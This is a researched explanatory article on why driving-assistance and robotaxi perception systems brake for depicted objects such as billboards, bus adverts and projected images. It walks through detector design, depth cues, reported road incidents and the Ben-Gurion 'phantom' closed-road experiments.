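# When self-driving cars mistake pictures for real people, vehicles and signs

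## How a driving system finds objects, and three ways a picture can mislead it

Robotaxis and the many new cars that can brake or steer themselves use software to find pedestrians, vehicles, traffic lights and signs in camera images, often with help from other sensors. The software sometimes mistakes a picture for the real thing, such as a photograph of a person on the side of a bus or a stop sign on a poster. A depicted object is an image of a person, vehicle, sign or road that someone has printed, painted, projected or put on a screen. Braking for one is a form of phantom braking, which means braking for a hazard that does not exist, whatever the cause. A picture can also hide a real hazard, as when a mural of a road covers a wall.

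### From camera frame to brakes

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) traces the classical design of driving systems over more than two decades. This design is a chain of separate modules for perception, prediction, planning and control. For example, information from a single camera frame that contains a parked van passes through each module in turn.

The frame is a grid of pixels. An object detector, a trained model that locates and classifies objects in an image, turns the grid into a short list. Each entry has a bounding box (the rectangle around the van), an objectness score between 0 and 1 for the model's confidence that the box contains any object, and a probability for each possible class. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025), which is about runways but uses a common format, defines the confidence score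 as the objectness score multiplied by the class probability. An objectness score of 0.9 and a van probability of 0.8 give a confidence score of 0.72. The software drops entries that score below a set threshold and removes overlapping duplicate boxes around the same van.

Detectors produce the list in different ways. *Deep Learning-Based Multi-Object Tracking* (2025), a survey, distinguishes three types: two-stage models, which propose regions and then classify them; single-pass models, such as YOLO; and DETR, which predicts the whole set of objects at once and needs no duplicate removal. In all of them, the basic entry for the van gives its position and class, but not whether it is solid.

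A single frame shows where an object is but not how it is moving, so a tracker links each object's boxes across successive frames to estimate its speed. In a drone example from the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), detection and tracking run at about 30 frames a second and the motion planner at about 10. Tracking helps against stray detections, because a patch of glare that resembles a van in one frame rarely does so for ten frames in a row. It does little against a photograph, which can produce the same box in frame after frame.

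Sensor fusion then combines the camera's results with those from radar or lidar. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their echoes. The distance is half the round-trip time multiplied by the speed of light, so a surface 80 metres away returns an echo after about half a microsecond, whatever picture is on it. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the robotaxi operator Waymo says it uses lidar for three-dimensional geometry, cameras for street signs and the colours of traffic lights, and radar for speed, and that radar also works through rain, fog and dust. Nebot and Berrio Perez report that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin, by contrast, use only cameras.

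The fused list goes to a prediction module, which forecasts where each road user will be over the next several seconds. Pedestrians are harder to forecast than a parked van, and the module could treat a photograph of a fashion model in mid-stride as someone about to step off the kerb. The planner picks a path and a speed that avoid the predicted positions, and the controller turns the plan into commands to the steering, throttle and brakes. Automatic emergency braking, which brakes without the driver when it predicts a collision, needs only part of this chain.

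Newer systems separate modules less sharply. Tesla's 2024 software replaced them with one neural network that runs from camera input to vehicle commands. Waymo also trains its main model end to end, but its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a component that fuses camera, lidar and radar data over time and still outputs explicit objects. This is useful in practice because engineers can check that the output contains the right things, as Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* points out. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, argues more generally that end-to-end systems keep their internal structure and link it to the final driving behaviour during training.

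End-to-end training does not by itself remove the problem of pictures, since the camera input is the same, and it makes the problem harder to diagnose if the network outputs only a braking command. Engineers then have to work out why the car braked, whereas a log of detected objects would show them a box marked "pedestrian" over a bus advert.

### What a detector learns from labelled images

To train a detector, people draw boxes around the objects in a large set of images and name the class of each. The training procedure runs the images through the network, measures how far its boxes and classes are from the human labels, and adjusts the network's internal weights to reduce the difference. Nobody gives the network a definition of a van, so it learns to respond to whatever visual patterns went together with the label "van" in the training images.

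In a convolutional network, a common type of neural network, small filters slide across the image. Gammelli and colleagues explain that filters in early layers respond to edges, while those in later layers respond to patterns that look more like whole objects. Each filter applies the same weights at every position, so a red octagon with white letters produces much the same response on a post at a junction as in the corner of a poster. Later layers cover more of the image and can also respond to an object's surroundings, but training encourages this only where the surroundings help to predict the labels.

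Researchers have long disagreed about which patterns matter most. An influential experiment by Geirhos and colleagues used images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a boat with the texture of a chair. Networks tended to classify these images by texture, while people tended to use shape, and many researchers concluded that such networks are biased towards texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues object to this design in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), partly because the borrowed texture filled the background as well as the object. They instead removed one type of information at a time and measured how accurate the networks remained.

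A standard ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, kept 80% of its accuracy when researchers smoothed away the texture in images. It kept 83% when they cut each image into a coarse grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys the overall outline. With a finer grid, which also breaks up local contours such as the curve of a wheel arch, it kept only 28%. Under the same treatment, people kept 76% and ConvNeXtV2, a newer network, kept 65%.

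These models classify whole photographs, and a driving detector may weigh the cues differently. The dispute matters less than one might expect for depicted objects, because a sharp colour photograph of a van preserves its outline, local contours, texture and colour. A network that relies on any mixture of these could respond to it. The photograph lacks depth and a place on the road.

### False alarms, misses and the person at the wheel

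A false positive occurs when the software reports an object that is not there, and a false negative occurs when it misses one that is. Raising the confidence threshold makes the software ignore more shadows and reflections, but also more half-hidden pedestrians. The threshold is a poor way to tell photographs from people, because a large, well-lit photograph may score higher than a real person at dusk.

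How much a false positive matters is open to dispute. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues, 2021) classes false positives as not safety-critical, though it grants that they can cause unnecessary braking or swerving. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) gives a reason to doubt that classification. It tested a simulated car in 16 scenes with a stop sign in a billboard or poster and 18 with a truck carrying a traffic light. The car stopped in unsafe places, including the middle of intersections and the freeway. Its planner followed simple rules and stopped for any sign the detector reported, so the experiment doesn't show how often real cars do this, but it does show that unnecessary braking can be a safety problem.

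The consequences also depend on who is responsible for the driving. A driver-assistance system warns, brakes or steers while a human driver stays responsible. The supervised systems that Nebot and Berrio Perez describe, which the industry calls Level 2, can handle an entire trip while the driver watches the road and stands ready to intervene. A driverless robotaxi, at Level 4, has nobody in the car with that duty. If the system misses a wall, a driver may still catch the mistake. A driver can also override needless braking, if they react before the car behind reaches them. Waymo argues that driving without a human exposes situations that supervision masks. Waymo has a commercial interest in saying so, but the point is fair and matters to anyone who wants to apply results from one kind of system to the other.

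### Obstacles, signs and open roads

The mistakes that pictures cause fall into three kinds, and a remedy for one may be useless for another.

A depicted obstacle is a picture of something the car must not hit, such as a person on a bus advert. A real pedestrian's nose, shoulder and trailing foot are at different distances from the car, whereas the advert is flat. A sensor that measures shape can therefore help, if the software uses it to check shape. The monitor that Buerkle and colleagues propose makes a weaker check, using lidar to test only whether something solid is where the main system has reported an object. The person on the bus passes this test because the bus is solid. A person on an overhead billboard should fail because the monitor ignores anything the car can drive under.

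A laser measures depth directly, but networks that estimate depth from a single camera image rely on what they have learned about how scenes usually look, so a picture can mislead them. Nguyen, Xu and Huang (2025), in *The 3D Mirage*, collected 468 photographs of street art, murals and large adverts, about 8% of them billboard-like. All six depth models they tested produced relief on flat or nearly flat surfaces. Cropping out some of the surrounding scene could make obstacles appear in a model's output that were absent when it processed the full image.

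Two cameras side by side do better than one. Near points shift more between the two views than far ones, so the system can work out distance from the size of the shift without recognising the object. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation*, tested both approaches on painted surfaces, printed pictures and screens. The single-image model Depth Anything V2 got the shift wrong by more than five pixels over 31% of the image area, compared with 3% for RAFT-Stereo, which matches two views. RAFT-Stereo did much worse on glass, with errors that large 47% of the time on the transparent parts of another dataset. Nguyen and colleagues note that the test scenes were table-tops and indoor walls, and the shift between two views shrinks with distance, so the 3% figure is weak evidence of how well RAFT-Stereo would handle a billboard far down the road.

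Depth does not distinguish a real stop sign from a poster of one, because both are flat with a printed face. The sign and the poster differ in where they stand and whether they apply to this road. Elhafsi and colleagues say that a detector which marks a stop sign on a billboard has arguably made a correct detection. They place the fault in the step from "there is a stop sign" to "this car must stop". They call such cases semantic anomalies, meaning familiar things in a combination that misleads the system. Their argument works less well for the bus advert, where no person is present under any interpretation.

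Evidence about whether a sign applies has to come from the rest of the scene. *Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning* (2026) uses the behaviour of other traffic. If the vehicles ahead all pass an apparent stop sign without stopping, the system probably misread it. This clue is missing on an empty road and wrong when the drivers ahead ignore a real sign. A detailed map can also provide evidence, and Waymo uses its maps as one more input alongside the sensors. But a temporary stop sign at roadworks is missing from the map, just as the poster is, so a car cannot dismiss a sign only because the map lacks it.

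A picture of an open road can hide an obstacle, because it shows free space where there is a solid surface. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) includes two examples among its hand-picked difficult cases, a truck with a mountain landscape on it and a backdrop that visually extends the road. The danger is a false negative, in which the system misses the obstacle and hits it, rather than a needless stop. Laser distance measurements help here, because a wall a few dozen metres away returns the pulses from that distance whatever is painted on it.

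The painted road may be the hardest of the three for a single camera. In *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, van Dijk and de Croon (2019) studied one depth network, MonoDepth, and found that it needed a strong edge where an object meets the ground. When they pasted a fridge and a dog into street scenes, neither of which appeared in the training images, the network did not reliably detect them and could render them as flat road. A painting that continues the asphalt down to the foot of the wall would weaken the edge that such a network depends on.

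Two related problems are easy to confuse with these. A lookalike resembles a signal or sign by accident, as when software takes the moon for an amber light or a round company logo for a speed limit sign. Better recognition of fine detail might be enough to tell a lookalike from the real thing, but finer detail only makes a good photograph match more closely. An out-of-use object is a real object that isn't serving its usual role, such as a traffic light being carried on the back of a delivery truck. It has depth, lenses and a housing, so it passes any test of shape, and a method that looks for flat or printed surfaces will never catch it. As with a depicted sign, only the surroundings show whether it applies.

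### A van on an overhead billboard

Van Dijk and de Croon describe two ways to calculate an object's distance from a single image. If the object's real height *H* is known, the distance is *Z* = *fH*/*h*, where *f* is the camera's focal length in pixels and *h* is the object's height in the image. If the object stands on flat ground, *Z* = *fY*/*y* also gives the distance, where *Y* is the camera's height above the road and *y* is the number of pixels between the horizon and the point where the object touches the ground.

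Suppose that *f* is 1,000 pixels and the camera sits 1.5 metres above the road. A billboard over the lane 80 metres ahead shows a photograph of a van, printed 4 metres tall with its lower edge 6 metres above the road. Real vans of this model are 2 metres tall. The printed van is 1,000 × 4 / 80 = 50 pixels tall in the camera image. Software that treats it as a real van calculates a distance of 1,000 × 2 / 50 = 40 metres, half the true distance. As the car approaches, the table compares the picture with a real van parked 40 metres from the starting point.

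| Car has driven | Distance to board | Printed van: height in image | Printed van: distance from size | Printed van: lower edge | Parked van: height in image | Parked van: tyres |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 80 m | 50 px | 40 m | 56 px above horizon | 50 px | 38 px below horizon |
| 20 m | 60 m | 67 px | 30 m | 75 px above horizon | 100 px | 75 px below horizon |
| 30 m | 50 m | 80 px | 25 m | 90 px above horizon | 200 px | 150 px below horizon |

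The estimated distance to a parked van should fall by one metre for every metre driven, but for the print it falls by half a metre. That mismatch could expose the picture, but a moving van would produce it too. If the car travels at 20 metres a second, the estimate falls by 10 metres a second, as it would for a real van ahead travelling at 10 metres a second. A tracker that relied only on size would report a slow vehicle in the lane. A life-size print produces no mismatch, and a print at half life size would register as an oncoming vehicle. The time to contact is four seconds in every case.

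An object's vertical position in the image is a more useful clue. As the car approaches, a real van's tyres move down the frame, while the printed van moves up. The second formula gives no ground distance for a point above the horizon, so the two methods cannot give matching distances for the printed van. This check requires a flat road and a known camera angle, so it is less reliable on hills or when the car pitches. MonoDepth accounted for only about 60 to 70% of a shift in the horizon.

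Nobody programs the formulas into a trained network, so researchers have to test whether it uses either cue. In 2019, Van Dijk and de Croon tested one network, MonoDepth, by pasting cars into street images, and found that it used a car's vertical position and ignored its size. When they shrank a car but left its ground contact in place, the estimated distance did not change. Zou and Marttinen (2026), in *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, tested eleven recent vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. They asked each model which of two objects was nearer. Accuracy dropped sharply when apparent size or vertical position was misleading, and vertical position had the stronger effect in eight of the eleven models.

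One of them, Qwen3-VL-8B, chose the nearer object in only 43% of computer-rendered scenes with a misleading vertical position, which is worse than chance. Yet a simple classifier applied to the model's internal representation of the two objects recovered the right order in 99% of such scenes, so the representation usually contained the correct order even when the model answered wrongly. The test used still images and questions about pairs of objects, conditions very different from driving. But driving systems have begun to include models of this type. Waymo, which uses one to interpret unusual scenes, says that they lack sufficient spatial awareness on their own and leaves split-second control to faster processing and sensor fusion.

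## Reports from public roads

A mistake much like the one involving the van on the overhead billboard has also happened on a real road. In May 2024 Chinese media reported that a Li Auto L9, a large SUV, had braked to a stop on an expressway in Hubei province because its software mistook vans pictured on a billboard for real ones. The car behind ran into it. Li Auto confirmed the mistake, which makes this the best supported of the four cases in the table.

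| Reported | Place | Vehicle | Picture | What the car did | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | G70 expressway, Hubei, China | Li Auto L9 Pro | Vans on a billboard over the road | Braked from 77 km/h to a stop; the car behind hit it | Owner's account, video, maker's admission |
| May 2023 (date of the stop) | A national road in China | Li Auto L7 | A sprinter on a billboard | Made an emergency stop | Press reports |
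| April 2021 | Not stated | Tesla Model 3 | A stop sign on a school-bus safety billboard | Braked repeatedly at the same spot, once from 35 mph to a stop | Owner's videos |
| Early 2026, event undated | Britain, perhaps London | Unnamed driverless car | Life-size film actors on the side of a bus | Made an emergency stop | An expert's spoken account |

### Vans above an expressway in Hubei

*误把广告牌当真车 高速紧急刹车致后车追尾* (2024), in the Fujian newspaper 海峡都市报, gives a detailed account in Chinese. The car's owner, from Xiangyang, said on social media that the driver behind had no time to swerve. The crash set off the airbags, caused minor injuries to the owner's hands and face, and damaged the rear of his car. The Autopian's *SUV With Emergency Braking Mistakes Billboard Ad For Real Car* places the crash on the G70 expressway at just under 50 mph. Carscoops' *Chinese SUV Duped By Billboard Brakes For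 Fake Crash, Causes Real Accident* gives the speed as 77 km/h and adds that the driver narrowly missed the crash barrier.

*Smart Driving Error Led to Rear-End Shunt, China’s Li Auto Says* (Wu, 2024) reports that Li Auto investigated the crash and found that its own software had mistaken a truck on a billboard for a real one parked ahead. The company promised to improve the software to prevent the error from recurring. The owner wanted 20,000 yuan (about $2,750) in compensation. Li Auto offered 4,000 yuan, and the two sides had not settled when Carscoops published its article. The admission is stronger evidence than the video alone, because a manufacturer can examine the car's data and has a commercial reason to prefer another explanation.

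The traffic police held the L9's owner fully responsible for the collision, although he had not chosen to stop. Their finding concerns legal duty, so it does not conflict with what Li Auto said about the cause. The company's customer service staff described the system as Level 2 and said drivers should keep their hands on the wheel.

The reports differ on some details. CarExpert doesn't mention injuries, whereas the owner described minor ones, and Wu places the billboard beside the road rather than above it. Several English-language articles discuss only automatic emergency braking, which can act while a person is doing all the driving. But 海峡都市报 and a 10 May 2024 post on X, which The Autopian reproduces with the video, both say that the driver had switched on driver assistance. Both accounts could be true if emergency braking activated while the assistance system was driving.

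Whether the car had lidar matters more, because it affects what can be concluded from the crash. Carscoops describes a lidar unit above the windscreen, and CarExpert says the lidar detected the vans. The Autopian lists lidar among the car's sensors, then notes that cheaper versions lack it. But Li Auto's staff identified the car as an L9 Pro, which finds obstacles ahead with cameras and millimetre-wave radar. According to TechNode's *Li Auto launches cheaper Pro version of L9 crossover* (2023), the Pro dropped the more expensive Max's lidar and had one 8-megapixel camera instead of six.

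Two other sources confirm that the car had no lidar. *Li Auto Launches L9 Pro with Horizon Journey™ 5 Solution*, an announcement by the chip supplier Horizon Robotics, identifies the car's assistance system as AD Pro, and Pandaily's *Li Auto to Equip All New Models with LiDAR* reports that AD Pro lacked lidar. The Autopian's remark that the L9's redundant sensors were not enough may be true of cameras and radar, but the crash is not evidence that lidar fails on such pictures.

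An engineer who develops automated driving told 海峡都市报 that software can rule out some false detections by checking whether the object's contact point is too high. This is the vertical-position check from the worked example, in which the printed van's lower edge stayed above the horizon. The engineer also suggested using two cameras to measure how far an object is above the road, as some low-clearance warning systems do.

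The radar did not prevent the stop either. 第一财经's *智驾事故反复出现，暴露了什么？* (2026), an article from a Chinese business news outlet, explains that road signs, footbridges and guardrails return strong radar echoes. Engineers therefore have the software discard some stationary targets so that the car does not brake for no reason on empty roads. If the L9 discarded the echo from the billboard, it may have acted on the camera alone. If it kept the echo, the metal structure may have seemed to confirm that something solid was ahead. Li Auto's statements in the press do not establish which happened.

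A needless stop at this speed can lead to a collision. A car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road, goes from 77 km/h to a standstill in about 2.7 seconds and 29 metres. Suppose a second car follows at the same speed, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react before braking equally hard. The second car travels 32 metres in that time, so it will hit the first if the gap between them is shorter than that. If the gap is 20 metres, the second car is going 43 km/h faster than the first when they collide. The driver in front can do little to prevent this, because the car loses half its speed in the first 1.3 seconds.

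A year earlier, in May 2023, a Li Auto L7 on a national road had made an emergency stop for a billboard picture of the Chinese sprinter Su Bingtian. Both Wu and 海峡都市报 call this an accident but describe only the stop. The two incidents involved different models and different kinds of object, a person and a van, so the weakness was not limited to one photograph. Wu adds that cars from Xpeng, Nio, Aito and Tesla have had similar accidents because of the limits of their assistance systems. She gives no details, so it is unclear whether any of these accidents involved pictures.

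### A stop sign on a school-bus billboard

On 14 April 2021, Tesla owner Andy Weedman posted on Twitter that his Model 3 kept braking on a stretch of road with no stop sign. After a few drives he had noticed a billboard, which Jalopnik's *This Billboard That Confuses Tesla Autopilot Is A Good Reminder* describes as a reminder to stop for school buses, with a picture of a stop sign next to an enormous police officer. Weedman then filmed the car approaching the billboard with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, switched on. The car slowed from 35 mph to a full stop in the middle of the road, according to Futurism's *Tesla Keeps “Slamming on the Brakes” When It Sees Stop Sign*.

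This coverage includes no statement from Tesla, so the case lacks the kind of confirmation that Li Auto provided. The repetition strengthens the case, because a patch of glare might cause one odd stop but would be unlikely to cause another at the same spot on a different day. However, a wrong entry in the car's map could also cause repeated stops there. To rule that out, someone would have had to cover the billboard and drive past again, or read the car's logs.

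Tesla's control for traffic lights and stop signs was also unfinished. Business Insider's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving tech keeps getting fooled by the moon* (2021) explains that Tesla had released the feature in early 2020 as a beta version, which owners had to switch on themselves. Weedman called the incident a fun edge case, meaning a rare situation that the developers had not allowed for, and expected more training to fix it.

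Jalopnik is less optimistic. It says Tesla could probably train the software to recognise a stop sign on a billboard, but the car might then ignore a real sign standing in front of one. The two can look alike in a single image. As the car moves, a nearby sign shifts across the image faster than a billboard behind it, which helps to tell them apart.

With the same 1,000-pixel focal length as in the van example, a real sign 30 metres ahead and 3 metres to the right of the camera appears 100 pixels right of centre. So does a point on a billboard 60 metres ahead and 6 metres to the right. After the car drives 10 metres, the sign is at 150 pixels and the point on the billboard is at 120. A sign printed on the billboard would have moved with the rest of the advert. Jalopnik's warning therefore applies mainly to software that judges each frame separately or sees the sign only briefly.

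Jalopnik also proposes putting a machine-readable code on genuine signs. Cars could then reject a poster without understanding the scene, but road authorities would have to mark every genuine sign before cars could safely ignore those without a code.

Speed-limit stickers on the backs of lorries, which show the lorry's own maximum speed, could cause a related problem. A camera in the car behind may read the number correctly, but the software could then wrongly apply the lorry's limit to the car. Unlike the billboard, the sticker moves with the traffic, so it could stay in view for minutes.

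### A film advert on a bus

John McDermid, a software expert at the University of York, advises the British government on autonomous vehicles. At the Science Media Centre in London in early 2026, he described a driverless car that had made an emergency stop because its software mistook life-size images of actors in a bus advert for people in the road. The advert was for the 2015 film *The Man from U.N.C.L.E.* The Telegraph reported his account, and DM News' *Driverless Car Slams Brakes After Mistaking Bus Advert for Pedestrians* relays it, adding that there were no reports of injuries.

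McDermid did not say when this happened or whose car it was. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, citing the Express, says it happened on a London street. The most detailed account, Guessing Headlights' *Waymo Panic-Stopped at a Bus Ad*, identifies the car as Waymo's in its headline but acknowledges that McDermid never mentioned the company.

The dates cast doubt on the headline. Bus adverts for a film usually run around its release, so the stop probably happened in about 2015, and Google's self-driving project was not called Waymo until December 2016. The stop also cannot have happened during Waymo's London pilot, because McDermid's story was already circulating by February and the pilot began in April 2026, with safety drivers at the wheel, according to LBC's *Waymo self-driving car wakes London street at 4am* (2026). Guessing Headlights also suggests that regulators made Waymo's cars overcautious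 by criticising how they behaved around school buses. That criticism came in 2025, so it could explain the stop only if the stop was recent and the car was Waymo's, and there is no evidence for either.

This leaves a second-hand account from a well-placed expert. It is credible because the L7 had also stopped for a picture of a person, but nobody can check it without a video, a log or the name of an operator. It is also hard to rule out that the car braked for the bus itself, a large, solid object close by, rather than for what was printed on its side.

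DM News argues that the car did what its designers intended, and that stopping for a possible hazard is better than the alternative. That is right if the choice is between stopping needlessly and hitting a pedestrian. But McDermid was worried about the drivers behind, whom a sudden stop takes by surprise, and the crash in Hubei shows that this concern is justified.

### Burger King, the moon and a lamp post

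Many of the better-known incidents involved no picture of the object. Soon after Tesla released its stop sign feature in 2020, an owner filmed his car slowing for a Burger King sign on a 40 mph road, then carrying on. Tesla fixed this in a later update. That October, Schrader (2020) described a Model 3 in front of two flags for Coop, a chain of service stations, in *Tesla Autopilot Confuses Red Text on a Flag for Stop Light*. The car's display showed the round red and orange letters as traffic lights, which flickered between red and yellow as the flags moved in the wind. In 2021 another owner filmed his Tesla repeatedly mistaking a low, yellow moon for an amber traffic light.

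These cases involve lookalikes, so we can learn little from them about how self-driving cars respond to photographs. Business Insider also mentions a Tesla that reacted to traffic lights carried on a truck, which were real but not in use.

More recent Chinese reports have the same limitation. On 18 April 2026 an Xpeng car braked to a stop in Yunnan province and the car behind hit it. The owner checked the footage and the site and concluded that the software had mistaken a lamp post's shadow for an obstacle. Xpeng studied the dashcam video and its own data and blamed interference from an "irregular target" to the right of the car. 世界新聞網's *路燈影子誤判成障礙物 智駕突高速煞停追尾 小鵬汽車致歉* reports that the company apologised and promised to improve how the software handles such scenes. The owner says it also offered him a child seat and advised him to turn emergency braking off until an update arrived.

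A Hong Kong report by 林, *路燈倒影誤當障礙物 小鵬P7+智駕觸發AEB急煞致追尾 官方致歉*, identifies the car as a P7+ travelling at 37 km/h. The owner said he had no time to take over, which is plausible because hard braking stops a car from this speed in about 1.3 seconds. The case confirms that false braking still causes crashes in 2026. The cause remains vague even after the maker examined the data, since "irregular target" could describe a shadow, a bent sign or a torn poster.

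A driver who expects the mistake can sometimes prevent a crash. Wenxuecity's *我曾信任系统,直到它操控着车撞向石墩* (2025) describes how Kang Lin, a professional tester of driving systems, approached a broken "slow" sign and guessed that the software might take it for a red light. He held his foot over the accelerator. When the software made that mistake and the car braked, he pressed the pedal at once and avoided a possible collision from behind. Kang has tested nearly every such system on the Chinese market, so his reaction is weak evidence of how an ordinary owner would respond.

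### What the complaint totals count

Complaints to regulators about phantom braking far outnumber news stories about billboards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal regulator of vehicle safety, opened an investigation on 17 January 2025 with 106 complaint reports attached. The file's title, NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025), describes what the cars did without giving a cause. California's attorney general has also investigated Tesla's safety claims and phantom braking after several complaints about the braking, according to OECD's *California Investigates Tesla Over Autopilot AI Safety and False Advertising* (2023), an entry in a database of AI incidents.

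Topalidou (2026), in *Drivers in France take legal action over ‘phantom braking’*, reports that eleven drivers filed a legal complaint about cars that stopped without warning, one of them at 100 km/h on a motorway. The French transport ministry is investigating possible faults in software or sensors. In the Netherlands, the insurer DAS has begun handling claims for rear-end crashes after false braking, according to OKDIARIO's *Lo llaman el ‘frenazo fantasma’ y es bastante peligroso*.

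The explanations given in Europe are mostly mundane. OKDIARIO lists shadows, sudden changes of light under bridges, branches on the road, reflections and badly calibrated sensors. Infostart's *Fantomfékezés, avagy amikor túl jó egy autó biztonsági rendszere* (2026), a Hungarian report, adds the edges of tunnels and overpasses. Neither article mentions pictures. The Hungarian report also describes a car that stopped for no visible reason as it approached a motorway tunnel. Emergency braking in the car behind prevented a collision, and the same kind of function had probably made the first car stop.

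The 106 American reports are therefore not good evidence about depicted objects. A driver who feels the car brake on a clear road can report the speed and the place, but usually cannot know what the software detected. Weedman needed several drives to find his billboard. Some complaints may well involve adverts that the driver never noticed, and many needless stops never lead to a complaint, so the total does not even set an upper limit on how often pictures cause them.

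The number of cars that could make this mistake is growing. Infostart reports that the European Union has required automatic emergency braking in new passenger cars since July 2024, and that since July 2026 the systems must also detect pedestrians and cyclists. Software that looks for people has more chances to mistake a person on a poster for a real one. OKDIARIO expects more needless braking under the new requirements, though it gives no figures. VERN, an association of Dutch professional drivers, advises its members to switch the systems off temporarily in crowded or chaotic traffic. That would prevent some false stops, but it would also remove the protection in traffic where drivers are most likely to need it.

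### Which mistakes become public

The most serious recent crashes in China involve the opposite error, in which a car fails to avoid something real. 第一财经 counts six or seven such cases made public since June 2025, in which cars with driver assistance hit obstacles such as an overturned van, a broken-down trailer or a utility pole hanging over the road. In one of them, in Suzhou in March 2025, a car killed a man who was setting out a warning triangle behind his own vehicle. The court noted that the Level 2 system could not recognise or avoid stationary obstacles, but it still convicted the driver and gave him a suspended sentence of eleven months.

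Both errors depend on how the car's software filters radar echoes. If engineers discard more echoes from stationary objects, the car brakes for fewer bridges and signs but misses more broken-down vehicles. A maker that tunes its software after a car stops for a billboard could make these misses more common. Nobody has shown that Li Auto's update did so, but besides a promise to stop the false alarms, a driver would want to know whether the car still detects stopped vehicles.

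The two errors also reach the public in different ways. A death brings in the police and the courts, whose findings may later become public. A car that brakes for a poster on an empty road leaves no public record unless its owner films it. Once there is a video, though, the story is funny enough to spread. The L9 story went from Hubei to Australian and American car sites within weeks. News coverage is therefore a poor guide to which error is more common.

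Estimating a rate requires knowing how many cars with the same software passed the same kind of picture without braking. The reports from Hubei do not give the number of other L9s that had driven under that billboard. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 such cars pass a board each day and that one pass in 1,000 ends in a needless stop. The board then causes a stop every 20 days on average, but someone who drives past it twice a day will experience one only every 500 days on average. A fault like this could be common on the road as a whole and still unknown to nearly every owner. The engineer who spoke to 海峡都市报 called such false detections quite common in driver assistance, and he may be right, but he gave no numbers.

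Some pictures fool human drivers too, so comparisons with them need similar care. Jalopnik wrote in 2021 that almost no human would mistake the stop sign on the billboard for a real one, which is surely right. But its article *Drivers Call Cops After Being Fooled By A Sticker* reports that in May 2026 several people called police in Macon, Missouri, about a man standing in the back of a lorry trailer, who was part of a photographic sticker on its doors. It also mentions a car in Glasgow that hit a wall, apparently because its driver mistook a mural for a tunnel.

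In October 2026 a tanker driver on the expressway from Delhi to Dehradun drove into a huge roadside billboard that showed a realistic multi-lane road, according to *印度司机误把广告牌上的路当真 视觉错觉引发热议* (2026) on the Chinese news site 中华网. From a distance the picture looked like a continuation of the expressway. Humans were driving in both the Indian and the Scottish crash. All four cases in the table involve needless stops, and the evidence of self-driving cars driving into a picture of an open road comes from staged tests.

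The known cases are also weak evidence about the cars on sale today. Tesla has replaced the software that Weedman used in 2021, and Horizon Robotics says that a newer version of Li Auto's AD Pro has lidar on every L-series model. But older cars are still on the road, and a software update cannot add lidar to an L9 Pro built in 2023. The simplest test of Li Auto's promise would be to drive an updated L9 Pro under the same billboard, but none of the reports describes anyone doing so.

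## Closed-road experiments with projected and printed images

From about 2019 to 2022, researchers at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev in Israel ran controlled tests of this kind on other driving systems. They showed the systems pictures, mostly on closed roads where no following car could hit the test car, and recorded the response. *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), by Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, defines a phantom as an image without depth that a driving system mistakes for a real object. ADAS stands for advanced driver-assistance system.

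The researchers tested two commercial products. The Tesla Model X can steer and brake under a driver's supervision, and the test car had radar and ultrasonic sensors as well as cameras. The Mobileye 630 PRO is an add-on camera behind the windscreen with a small display, which the team fitted to a Renault Captur. The Mobileye informs the driver but doesn't steer, brake or accelerate, according to Ars Technica's *Signs from above*. A mistake by the Tesla could therefore lead to braking, while the Mobileye could only show a wrong symbol or give a false warning.

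### A pedestrian projected onto the road

The team projected a picture of a pedestrian onto a closed road and drove the Model X towards it with cruise control set to 18 mph. The car braked to 14 mph. Its dashboard showed that it had detected a pedestrian, so the cause of the braking is much clearer than in most reports from public roads. Nassi and colleagues also show the Tesla treating a projected car as a real one.

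WIRED's *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot* (2020) describes a Tesla stopping for a pedestrian projected for a fraction of a second. But the speeds the team published show a loss of only 4 mph, a far milder response than the Li Auto L9's stop from 77 km/h.

The position of the head reveals more, because every point on a flat road, including any picture lying on it, appears below the horizon in the camera image. If the camera is 1.5 metres above the road, the head of a standing adult 1.75 metres tall appears above the horizon at any distance. Software could use this difference to reject a projected adult, but a real child shorter than 1.5 metres would fail the same check, so it would be unwise to ignore everything that fails it.

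The published account describes a single run, in which the car made the mistake. This proves that the mistake is possible, but it is statistically compatible with any true error rate above about 5%. WIRED also notes that the projections worked at night, when they were visible. A printed advert is easiest to see by day, so the result does not show how the car would have responded to a bus advert at noon.

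### How long a sign has to be visible

The team also measured how long a projected sign had to be visible before the Tesla detected it. They projected stop signs at 24 frames a second onto a white screen two metres in front of the car. In the first of 24 videos, the sign appeared for one frame in each second, or about 41 milliseconds (ms). In the second it appeared for two consecutive frames, and so on up to a full second. Within each video, the sign appeared one frame later each second, so the result did not depend on one particular moment in the cycle.

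The Tesla detected every sign that was visible for longer than 416 ms (ten frames). A video that shows the sign for *n* consecutive frames contains 25 − *n* appearances, so playing each video with *n* above ten once gives 105 appearances. If these were independent trials, detecting all 105 would put the miss rate below about 3%, with 95% confidence. But the car and the screen stayed the same, so the trials were not fully independent. The longest durations also had very few appearances, and the full-second video had only one.

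In *Tesla and Mobileye autopilots duped by “phantoms”*, Moiseev (2021) explains that a system might wait before it reacts to reduce false positives from things such as dirt on the lens. Like tracking, a delay does little against an ordinary poster, which can stay in view for several seconds.

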